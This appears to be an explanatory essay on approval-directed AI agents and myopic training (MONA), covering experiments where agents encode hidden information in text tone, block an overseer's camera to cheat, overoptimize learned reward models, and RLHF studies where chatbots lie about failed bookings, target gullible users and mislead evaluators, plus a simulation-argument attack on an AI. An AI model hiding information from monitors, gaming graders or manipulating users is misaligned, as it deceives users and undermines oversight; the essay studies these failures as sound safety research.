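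In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in the tone, so the penalty wasn't what caused it to use a code. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

MONA removes the agent's incentive to encode the nationality in the summary, but at the second step the agent still scores higher if it can work out the nationality from the summary. There are only two nationalities, so it needs just one bit of information. Filan wondered whether a summary might carry accidental traces of the nationality, and Lindner accepted that stronger training might teach the agent to use them.

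In a further experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, using opening bids such as 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal how much an item was worth to them, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. This left no lasting turn-taking for MONA to prevent, and agents trained with MONA also bid up to their limits.

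### A camera that an agent can block

The third experiment allowed longer plans. An agent on a small grid pushes boxes into a hole and earns 1 for each box, minus 0.01 for every step it takes. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

The researchers trained a separate policy to push in one box and stop, and used its expected success from each position as the measure of approval. Blocking the camera doesn't bring that policy closer to finishing, so the action gets no extra approval. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few moves and eventually from nearly all of them.

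They then added random errors to the approval, since a real overseer makes mistakes. An agent with a one-step horizon now often failed at the task, but a longer horizon made up for the errors. Lindner recalls that roughly 5 to 15 steps gave good behaviour. The agent was incompetent below that range and cheated above it. In other versions, the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, so cheating took more steps and the safe range extended further. To choose a horizon this way, a developer has to know how many steps the shortest exploit takes, which nobody knows outside a toy world.

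Random errors are also the least harmful kind, because they are unlikely to reward every stage of an exploit. An overseer with a consistent blind spot might do so. Lindner considers it an open question whether people have blind spots that favour the first steps of an exploit.

Another test supports the explanation that MONA works by changing the agent's incentives. MONA might have worked only because the agent never discovered that it could block the camera, so the researchers started training from a policy that always blocked it. The agent unlearned this behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch.

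### When the approval already contains the result

Overseers will be tempted to replace their own forecasts with something more accurate, but when Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, the agent was soon putting the applicant's nationality into the tone of the summary again. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the score of that decision as the approval. This happened even though the agent still learned only from the immediate score on each summary and the frozen copy never learned.

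The frozen copy could be influenced without a code, because an untrained model already tends to accept applicants whose summaries sound favourable. The approval for a summary now included the outcome of the decision, so the whole exploit fitted into one step. Early in ordinary training, too, the agent's summaries influenced an untrained decision-maker about as much as they influenced the agent itself. The agent only later developed signals that it could read better than the frozen copy could.

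An accurate forecast can have the same effect as an observed result. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how well each summary will do. Traders who notice the hidden nationality will correctly predict a high score, and she will approve of the summary without knowing why it does well. In *MONA*'s account, approval is safest when the overseer imagines finishing the task herself and asks whether the action would help. Asking how useful the action looks if the agent carries on is somewhat less restrictive. An overseer who plays out the whole task and scores the final result is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

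Filan pointed out that the danger comes from an overseer who can see that a plan will succeed but not how. An overseer who doesn't foresee the profit from an exploit won't reward the preparations for it, and one who foresees the profit and understands its source will object. Lindner found it hard to imagine a person between these two, so Filan suggested an agent that proposes to set up a company or another computer program. The overseer can check that the new system will pursue the right target and reasonably expect it to succeed, without knowing how it will do so. Lindner agreed that approval must avoid this problem and said that the researchers had no general answer. The example also shows that a small step by the agent can start something large.

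### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

The camera experiment took its approval from a policy that already encoded the right behaviour, whereas Arthur has to learn approval from examples. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took a step towards learned approval by training two simple classifiers on recorded moves. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the exploit. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

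| Training | Exploit | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released. The last row is new and comes from a single run with classifiers trained on 512 examples.

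With ideal approval, the agent learned to do the task without cheating. With learned approval, its cheating rate was also zero, but it failed at the task in about 88% of episodes, and an agent that moved at random would probably not cheat either. Cheating requires the agent to push one box in front of the camera and then two into the hole, which is unlikely when it can rarely get even one into the hole.

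Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps. An episode can take up to 50 steps, so the best run, at 1,536 steps, may have included as few as 31 episodes. Heath says that with hundreds of times more training, the agent could either learn the task properly or find moves that the classifiers wrongly favour and learn to block the camera. It is also unclear whether the learned approval restrained the agent or was too weak to teach it anything. It would help to know how often an ordinary agent cheats after 1,536 steps, because if that agent never cheats either, the learned approval may have contributed nothing.

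Even a long and successful run wouldn't show that the approach works when nobody can recognise the exploit. One of Heath's classifiers learns what the exploit looks like, so somebody must be able to recognise it in the training data, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to.

### Good moves that nobody would have approved

The same restriction that keeps the agent from learning exploits the overseer can't foresee also keeps it from learning good strategies she can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts, who later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have found the move difficult or impossible to learn, because people didn't foresee where it would lead.

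Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is too pessimistic. When Lee came back to the board and saw the move, he thought about it for a long time rather than dismissing it, and the commentators partly understood it too. A panel of strong players might well have approved of it after a debate. Other discoveries by Go programs would be harder to approve, such as openings that look bad until you follow them for ten moves. Filan proposed training a Go program on a good amateur's judgement to see how far it gets beyond the amateur's level, which would directly measure how much this kind of training limits performance.

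If the approval for each action equals how well an expert would do after it, and training always finds the best action, then the agent does at least as well as the expert. It could always copy her next move, so any move it prefers must be at least as good by her own standard. How far it can exceed her depends on how much better she is at judging work than at doing it. Lindner is optimistic about research, where he often recognises an excellent proposal that he would never have come up with himself.

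How much performance MONA gives up also depends on how accurate the reward was. On the programming task, MONA scored lower only on the faulty reward and did better on the held-back tests. In Go, the reward for winning is exactly right, so any drop in reward is a real drop in performance. Approval is also expensive to collect.

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues judged the systems of the time too weak to need MONA, and recommended monitoring them for exploits instead. Lindner said the team had hoped for a realistic demonstration but hadn't achieved one. He pointed out that chatbot developers already do something close to MONA when they train a model on people's ratings of single replies.

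### An agent that plans anyway

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that training an agent one step at a time doesn't make it think one step at a time. If the overseer's approval reflects long-term results, the agent has to work out those results to predict what she will approve of. In fact, any approval function M gives the correct long-term values for some ordinary reward, namely

R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

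where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An agent trained over the long term on R and an agent trained myopically on M therefore have the same best policy, as long as neither can tamper with its training.

Ngo also doubted that myopic training protects the overseer from manipulation. His example is an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. The overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If she imagines pro-AI propaganda that persuades her or that she thinks will sell, she approves of the opening, and the agent is rewarded for the first step of a long manipulative plan. Ngo argued that if she can't forecast the book in that much detail, she can't teach the agent to write a good one either.

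Lindner accepts that a manipulative long-term planner could score as well as possible under MONA. But he argues that training is unlikely to produce one, because it changes a model gradually, and each small change has to increase the approval for a single step. In the loan task, a coded summary would have been a good solution under MONA, but the agent didn't learn it because no small change towards it increased approval.

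Filan answered with a deliberately far-fetched story in which each step does earn approval. An agent designs chemicals, and one of them happens to make people slightly woozy and generous. The overseer foresees that she will take it and give a high rating. She treats that rating as a good sign, so she approves of the design now. The agent then learns to make the next chemical a little stronger. Lindner did not object to the logic but doubted that people judge this way. That doubt seems fair for a person who thinks about what a chemical does. It is less reassuring if a model or a market forecasts the rating, as the frozen copy in the loan task showed.

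The post about *MONA*, drawing largely on Ngo, also concedes that an agent may have acquired goals that differ from its reward, and may use a single step to commit its later selves to pursuing them. Myopic training gives the agent no reason to do this, but won't discourage it if the step looks as good to the overseer as any other.

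## When the search for approval finds the errors in the learned model

Decoupled approval and myopic training are both meant to protect the overseer's judgement from the agent, but neither protects the agent's model of that judgement. Arthur has no ratings for most of the actions it compares, so it relies on predicted ratings, and the action with the highest prediction is often one that the model overrates. This can happen without Arthur manipulating Hugh or tampering with the score file.

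Suppose the office assistant drafts 1,000 replies to the angry supplier, and the user would rate each one 0.6. The assistant's predicted ratings are right on average, but each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The assistant sends the reply with the highest prediction. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.24 standard deviations, so the assistant expects a rating of about 0.76 and gets 0.6.

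| Replies considered | Highest prediction, on average | True rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.84 | 0.6 |

For large n, the largest of n errors averages roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so the gap keeps growing, but slowly.

The error does no harm here because the replies are equally good. It can do harm when the predictions are less accurate for unusual actions. Suppose the assistant also considers some strange replies, such as threats or flattery, that the user would rate 0.2. It has hardly any ratings of similar replies, so its prediction errors for these have a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten replies of each kind, the highest prediction averages 0.68 for ordinary replies and 0.51 for strange ones. With 1,000 of each, the averages are 0.76 and 0.85, and the assistant usually sends a strange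 reply.

That reply may well be manipulative, even though the assistant gave it no credit for changing the ratings. Using the same forecast of the user's condition for every action doesn't prevent this, because whatever condition she is in, the assistant is wrong about how she would rate the reply.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and the usual remedy is to discount high predictions according to how unreliable they are. If the assistant knew how bad its predictions were for strange replies, it would treat a prediction of 0.85 for such a reply as almost entirely error. Arthur maximises an expected rating, so it would make this discount automatically if its probabilities were right. But Arthur would need to know how large its errors are for the actions on which it has the least evidence.

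### How far a learned model can be pushed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with language models. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled which of two answers was better, and they used those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then searched for answers that a small model scored highly, and scored the same answers with the large model. As they searched harder, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

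In one version, a language model wrote n answers and the small reward model picked the best. The researchers measured how far this moved the answers from the language model's usual ones by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for the best of n is

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d = √K, the true improvement closely followed

R = d · (α − β · d),

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The improvement peaks at d = α / 2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, where K is four times as large. If the best of 100 answers is the peak, for example, then the best of about 5 million is no better than a random answer. That last figure is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

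Independent, normally distributed errors couldn't have caused the fall. If the true ratings and such errors vary equally, half of any predicted advantage is real, and a longer search still finds better answers. Gao and colleagues think the search reached answers unlike those the small model had learned from. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond some length.

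More data and larger reward models both helped. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which is discouraging for an assistant with fifty ratings. Collecting fresh labels during training should also help. When the researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the improvement followed d · (α − β · ln d) instead. If developers retrain the reward model k times during reinforcement learning, the formula implies an extra improvement of β · d · ln k, assuming α and β stay the same.

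The experiment leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want, because it treats the large reward model as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues also considered their language models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train a language model on people's choices without building a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that generate several answers and pick the best.

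How much searching a given amount of data can support was unclear until recently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons. They tested how the best achievable improvement depends on M, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the human's place, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers to choose from. When the labels contained no random errors, √(ln M) accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. (For the smallest reward model, plain ln M fitted about equally well.)

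Extra data therefore adds very little improvement. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling the improvement from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Because K is close to ln n, the limit also suggests that the number of options considered, n, should grow no faster than M, up to a constant factor. If a rating is worth about as much as a comparison, an assistant with fifty ratings has little to gain from comparing thousands of replies.

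The proof by Aouad and colleagues uses a reward model whose score is always the expected true reward given the comparisons. With such a model, the selected answer is on average as good as its score, so extra searching neither helps nor does harm. Extra searching does harm when the model's scores differ from the expected true reward, as they did in Gao and colleagues' models.

### A stand-in for the overseer

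In 2018, Demski worried about how anyone could trust a learned model of the human's evaluations, and how an approval-directed agent could compete with one that plans ahead. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes notes that even a person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so no human could evaluate all of an AI's plans directly. The curves of Gao and colleagues show what can happen when a search exploits the differences between the real overseer and a learned model.

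Byrnes restates the second worry as a problem of understanding. A stand-in that evaluates plans inside the AI's thinking has to follow the ideas behind them, while an overseer who judges only results doesn't. If the AI is inventing futuristic nanotechnology, it might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", and a model of the present overseer can't sensibly judge whether it should. Gao and colleagues' experiment can't measure this problem, because their large reward model supplied the correct score for every answer.

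The two worries also make each other worse. If the stand-in gives every unfamiliar idea a low rating, the AI can't get beyond what its overseer knows. If its ratings of unfamiliar ideas are mostly noise, a long enough search will pick one of those ideas, as with the strange replies to the supplier. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the stand-in can evaluate, since a new concept usually grows out of older ones. This seems helpful for honest ideas, but the AI would then be searching for explanations that the stand-in rates highly, and some of those will be wrong.

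### Approving of the steps as well as the action

Even a perfect model of Hugh would predict high ratings for actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. Christiano's answer, in his original Arbital post, was to have Hugh approve of Arthur's internal decisions too, such as which calculation to run, which fact to look up and which action to consider next. An ordinary program would make these decisions in whatever way best predicts Hugh's ratings, so it would pursue a goal internally. Christiano wanted Arthur to take each internal step because Hugh would rate that step highly.

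An action that wins approval by mistake would then be hard to reach, because no approved line of thought leads to it. *Concrete approval-directed agents* gives the example of a thought process that looks for unknown security flaws in order to seize the maximum approval. An overseer who could see this process would disapprove of it, so Arthur wouldn't start the search.

This works best when a bad search looks different from good work. The user can easily object if the office assistant starts reading about the software that stores its scores. But trying another wording to see whether the predicted rating goes up could be either careful editing or a search for the model's errors. The user might approve of every such step and still end up with a reply that has a high predicted rating but that she doesn't like.

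Somebody also has to rate Arthur's decisions, but Christiano imagined billions of small ones each second, which only a hypothetical Hugh could think through. A learner that has only examples also needs a stand-in for these ratings, so Demski's first worry applies here too. If the stand-in misjudges one step in a million and Arthur takes a billion steps a second, it makes 1,000 mistakes every second. Scattered mistakes may do little harm, but the effects of a consistent preference for some kind of thought could add up to a large change in Arthur's thinking.

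Predicting how Hugh would rate a step takes further steps, and Christiano accepted that a program can't choose all of them by approval. For example, a program moves a number from one part of memory to another because that is the next instruction, and checking whether Hugh would approve would mean moving more numbers. At the lowest level, the program follows code and rules of thumb that somebody chose because they tend to produce approved behaviour. Christiano pointed out that goal-directed programs, at that level, also follow instructions that have no goal of their own.

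In a neural network, however, training chooses most of those rules of thumb. The follow-up Arbital post, *Abstract approval-direction*, describes two ways to judge an internal decision, by the rating of the action it finally leads to or by a separate rating of its own. Christiano preferred separate ratings. He said the usual way of training networks, which works backwards from the output, could count as a crude version of them. But if it is too crude, the system in effect optimises the final rating, and nothing discourages a search for exploits. This didn't trouble him much in the abstract setting, where the rating is right by definition, but it worried him more when real people supply the ratings. He also admitted in *Concrete approval-directed agents* that it wasn't clear how to analyse a system built from approval-directed parts.

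One reader of the proposal objected that internal approval only moves Hugh's errors down a level. A defender replied that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process proposes the steps, so that the process can't easily find his errors, but conceded that even a stupid process will find some if it searches long enough. The reply therefore depends on short searches as well as a good overseer.

### Agents that aim at a high grade

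Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people should stop designing agents that aim for a high score from a grader, because such an agent is looking for inputs that fool the grader. The grader could be a learned model, a person or the answer to a hypothetical question, such as how highly Einstein would have rated a plan. An agent that wants the highest such rating can look for plans that would have fooled Einstein, even though he is dead and nobody can influence him.

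Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version the boy comes to value hard work, and in another he values whatever his mother would *evaluate* as hard work. At first the two boys behave alike. But the mother is attracted to the gym teacher, and she rates any plan slightly higher if it involves him. The second boy notices and starts spending time near the gym. His model of her gives good behaviour an 8 or a 9, but if he became far more intelligent, he might discover a meaningless pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that the model scores at 10 million. The first boy has no reason to look for such a pattern, because he values the hard work itself.

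Turner thought it about 95% likely that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent. He wanted to give up on approval-directed agents, among other designs, but only when they have a rich choice of actions. He expected the problem to be mild with a handful of possible actions. If an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expected a smart agent to find and exploit seriously misleading ones.

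The arithmetic from the supplier example supports the distinction. A 200-word message with ten plausible choices for each word has 10^200 versions. If the errors were independent and normal, the largest would be about 30 standard deviations, or 1.5 on a scale that ends at 1. No agent can read all those messages, and similar messages have similar errors, so this figure doesn't predict the largest error an agent would actually find. But an agent that gets better at searching behaves as though it were comparing more messages.

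Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that plans can exploit a grader, but he didn't accept that Turner had found a safer design. Turner's comparison assumes that the mother succeeds in giving the first boy the right values. She might instead raise a boy who values difficult tasks and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. An agent that pursues slightly wrong values with great skill is dangerous too. Shah added that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors.

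Turner replied that slightly wrong values are much less fragile than a slightly wrong grader. Shah gave the example of an AI that values diamonds and runs factories to make them. While looking for ways to cut costs, it finds a cheaper method that leaves a few impurities. Its search for savings is also a search for cases where its concept of a diamond is too broad, and Shah asked how this differs from exploiting a grader. Turner answered that such an agent wants to avoid mistakes about what a diamond is, while an agent that values the grader's score seeks them out, but Shah still didn't see the difference.

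Neither persuaded the other. Turner later said he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line between the two kinds of agent, and they disagreed mainly about how hard each kind is to build. Shah's factory example shows that any strong search tends to find errors in the concept that guides it. Turner still seems right that this problem is worse when the agent has a motive to study the grader.

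Turner's criticism is about what an agent aims at, and he didn't object to grades as a training signal. A network trained on ratings may never compare predicted ratings. Arthur compares them by definition, so the criticism applies to Arthur more directly than to the agents trained with decoupled approval or MONA. But Arthur doesn't make long plans to raise its predictions. It picks the action with the highest predicted rating from whatever list it has, and the danger depends on how long and varied that list is.

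A designer could also have Arthur pick at random from the highest-rated tenth of the actions that a person might plausibly take, instead of always taking the top one. If one in 1,000 of those plausible actions is strange, Arthur takes a strange one at most 1% of the time, even if the model rates all the strange ones highest. Turner asked where the starting distribution and the cut-off for this remedy would come from. Human behaviour is a natural starting point for office work, but it contains few examples of things people can't yet do.

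### Pride as an imagined judge

Byrnes argued in March 2026 that people already have an internal judge that approves or disapproves of their plans as they make decisions. In his example, Alex imagines a judge who is appalled by the plan to win an honest man's praise by deceit. Alex takes pride in his honesty, and thinking of himself as honest gives him a small burst of pleasure, which Byrnes attributes to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward".

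The theory of the brain behind this is Byrnes's own, but it is a familiar fact that some people keep to their standards when they are sure nobody will ever know, or even when they expect the people they love to despise them for it. They aren't simply planning to win approval later. For Byrnes, this makes approval-direction clearly compatible with powerful general intelligence, where before it only sounded plausible.

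However, Alex doesn't test his imagined judge very hard, because he considers a few plans and drops the shameful ones. Like people in general, according to Turner, he isn't searching all possible plans for the one his judge would rate highest. The example also does little to answer Demski's second worry. Byrnes remarks that a string theorist might take pride in living in a way that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, although neither could assess a paper on string theory.

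A commenter raised a more basic objection. If the imagined approval differs from what is actually good, "there is no feedback loop to correct it". The admired man may never learn what Alex imagines he thinks, and the cartoon character can't. Arthur is better off because the real Hugh can keep entering ratings, and the formula of Gao and colleagues suggests that fresh labels help. But Arthur may already have influenced the Hugh who gives those labels. If the designers stop collecting ratings to prevent manipulation, the learned model's errors become permanent.

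Another commenter asked whose approval an AI would come to care about, and suggested that a large group of identical AIs might seek one another's approval instead of people's. Alex's case can't settle that, because he chose whom to admire.

Byrnes replied that the post "contains no plan for technical AGI alignment" and that he doesn't have one. To learn which motives a brain can have, he studies what people sometimes do, much as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without building a plane that looked like a bird. The example shows that an imagined judge can restrain a person who considers a few plans at a time, but it gives no method for building the right judge into a machine.

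### Overseers who might be simulated

A clever argument about where a predictor is running can also cause it to make errors. In *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, Christiano describes a message that urges an AI to run a certain program. The program would create N copies of the AI in exactly its present state. Whenever a copy would have consulted its user, other software would answer in her place, in favour of running the program. The message adds that there is a small probability, ε, that someone has already run the program on the computer the AI is using.

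Suppose the office assistant gets this message, with N equal to a billion and ε to one in a million. The real user would give running the program a 0 and ignoring the message a 1, and the impostor would do the reverse. The assistant therefore runs the program if it estimates that the impostor is more likely than the user to do the rating. Let q be the probability that the copies exist, whether because of an earlier attack or because the assistant runs the program.

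The assistant could count copies. It expects qN simulated assistants and one real one, so the probability that it is simulated is

qN / (qN + 1).

Even if it is certain that it will ignore the message, q is one in a million, so qN is 1,000. The probability is then 99.9%, so it runs the program.

It could instead ask first whether the copies exist, and only then which one it is likely to be. The probability is now

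q · N / (N + 1),

which is about one in a million if the assistant expects to ignore the message and almost 1 if it expects to run the program. Either forecast makes itself come true, as with NULL and HACK. An assistant that took no notice of simulations would ignore the message in any case.

The attacker needs only an argument that the copies might exist. It doesn't need access to the real user, and it doesn't have to run any copies beforehand. Christiano thought that distant strangers or a future civilisation could attempt the same attack if they knew enough about the AI to simulate it convincingly.

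One defence he considered was to train the AI on many temporary copies, so that it learns to predict what happens on one "real" computer. But an attacker might simulate the whole training process, including that computer. Another defence was to have many AIs share their corrections. If a million of them face the same message and each consults a person 1% of the time, about 10,000 get a human answer at once, and the rest can learn from those answers before they do anything irreversible.

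A separate watchdog program could call the user whenever it estimates more than a one-in-a-million chance that she would consider an action a critical failure. For this to work, it needs to assign a probability of only about one in a million to being in the real world. An assistant that counts copies would assign about one in 1,000 if there were a billion copies, so the watchdog would call her. With a million billion copies, that probability would fall to one in a billion, and the watchdog would not call her.

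Christiano doubted that the problem would be a deal-breaker. He expected it to show up in fairly weak systems long before it could cause a catastrophe, and thought it was far removed from the failures of practical software. He thought the most promising defence was to shape how the AI thinks. He wanted an AI that could understand the possibility of simulated copies without acting differently because of it, just as a person at work doesn't ask whether there is really a human on the other end of the line. To build one, developers would need to know which thoughts lead to its decisions.

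## What language models do when they are trained on people's judgements

Most of these arguments are about agents that nobody has built. The closest systems in wide use are language models trained on people's judgements of their answers, and researchers have measured the effects of that training.

### How the usual training differs from Arthur's rule

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, lists its three steps:

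1. The language model learns to imitate answers that people wrote.
2. People compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In step 2 the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

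1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance.

The reward model plays the same role as Arthur's learned model of approval, since it is trained on some judgements and predicts the rest. But training makes the language model more likely to give answers that scored well, rather than having it compare predicted ratings and pick the highest. The person judging an answer reads it first, so an answer can raise its own rating by changing her mind.

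Suppose the office user asks whether she still owes a supplier money. She could get a careful answer, with advice to check her bank statement, or a confident but incorrect argument that she owes it.

| Answer rated | User not convinced by the argument (h = 0) | User convinced by it (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If she sees one answer at a time and the argument convinces her, she rates the careful answer 0.7 and the wrong one 0.8, so training favours the wrong one. Arthur would choose the wrong answer only if it estimated the chance that she was already convinced at more than 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%.

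Comparisons come slightly closer to Arthur's rule, because the rater reads both answers before choosing and so is in the same state when she judges them. Anything that raises all her ratings equally, like the glowing summary, cancels out. A convincing argument doesn't, because once she believes it, she compares a rating of 0.4 with one of 0.8. When she gives a thumbs up to a single answer, neither effect cancels out.

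### Chatbots that learn which users to exploit

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs up and thumbs down. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, training made the approved answers more likely and the others less likely, and the new version of the chatbot went into the next round. There were four settings:

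- In therapy talks, a user described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and wanted encouragement.
- In political conversations, a user's question gave away the user's own opinion.
- In bookings, a user asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see.
- In advice conversations, a user was undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, and rated the chatbot after making a choice.

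The chatbot had been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and violence, reporting failed bookings as successful, and leaving out the risks of whatever an undecided user was considering. It also agreed with political views, however extreme. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

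Some of these results are more relevant to Christiano's claim than others. The users in the therapy and political settings already wanted agreement before the chatbot responded. An approval learner that predicted their ratings correctly would also agree with them and would gain nothing from changing their minds, so the problem in these settings is the choice of overseer.

The advice setting is much closer to what Christiano had in mind. A user who tried the harmful action had a pleasant experience and then rated the chatbot more generously. Training rewarded the chatbot for causing that good mood, which Arthur's rule does not reward. However, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

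In the booking setting, a user who reads "your flight is booked" and believes it gives a thumbs up, but the same user would object if asked to rate the action "tell me that my flight is booked when it isn't". Arthur avoids the lie only if it predicts the user's rating of the action rather than of the message.

Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Most gave sensible feedback, and a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else good advice. In the main version, the background hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect didn't rely on that hint.

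This behaviour is hard to find. An inspector who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a user from the 2%. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with this mixture scored the same as the original.

An approval learner that chose its responses to each user by predicting that user's own ratings would make the same distinction. Christiano's Arthur has one overseer, whom the designers chose. If every chatbot user oversees their own conversations, some overseers will be people nobody would have chosen. Paid raters are safer in one respect, because the chatbot usually has no information about them and can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share.

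Judging one step at a time didn't prevent harmful behaviour either. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, but that was long enough for the model to lie or give harmful encouragement. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

They then tried to make the chatbot less harmful by changing its training data. Mixing in standard safety data, up to three quarters of the total, hardly reduced the harm in therapy conversations but improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket. But the chatbot learned to discourage users from taking the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York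 in this weather, and the filter didn't remove those conversations.

When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had included no such reasoning. Someone who read this reasoning would learn that the chatbot was willing to steer people, but would be misled about why.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them exploitable. It therefore shows that a model can learn through training to identify exploitable users if they exist, but it does not measure how many there are.

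### Do people get worse at judging the answers?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well real people could judge a language model's work on two tasks. In one, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. An evaluator who could read the story had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and an evaluator who could run tests on it had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes.

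Researchers trained two versions of the story model, one using a reward model built from people's judgements of the kind of arguments it writes and the other using a reward model built from general chat preferences. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
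|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general chat preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly increased the share of answers that were correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The evaluators hadn't reduced their effort, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

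The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the tests evaluators thought of.

The cause is less certain. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model saw only the beginning of each story, about 480 tokens (words or parts of words) out of an average of 5,000. In 86 to 88% of cases, that wasn't enough to determine the answer. Because the language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't check it, training could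 teach the language model little except persuasion.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with chat preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score rose with it. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They still didn't see the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy, so that pattern also depended on something else in the original set-up.

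They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they reran only one of the three set-ups. They found milder faults in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the models were trained. But the study is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model and its judge both have access to the facts. This fits Wen and colleagues' own check, in which rewarding the models for correct answers instead of approval improved correctness and made the models mislead people far less.

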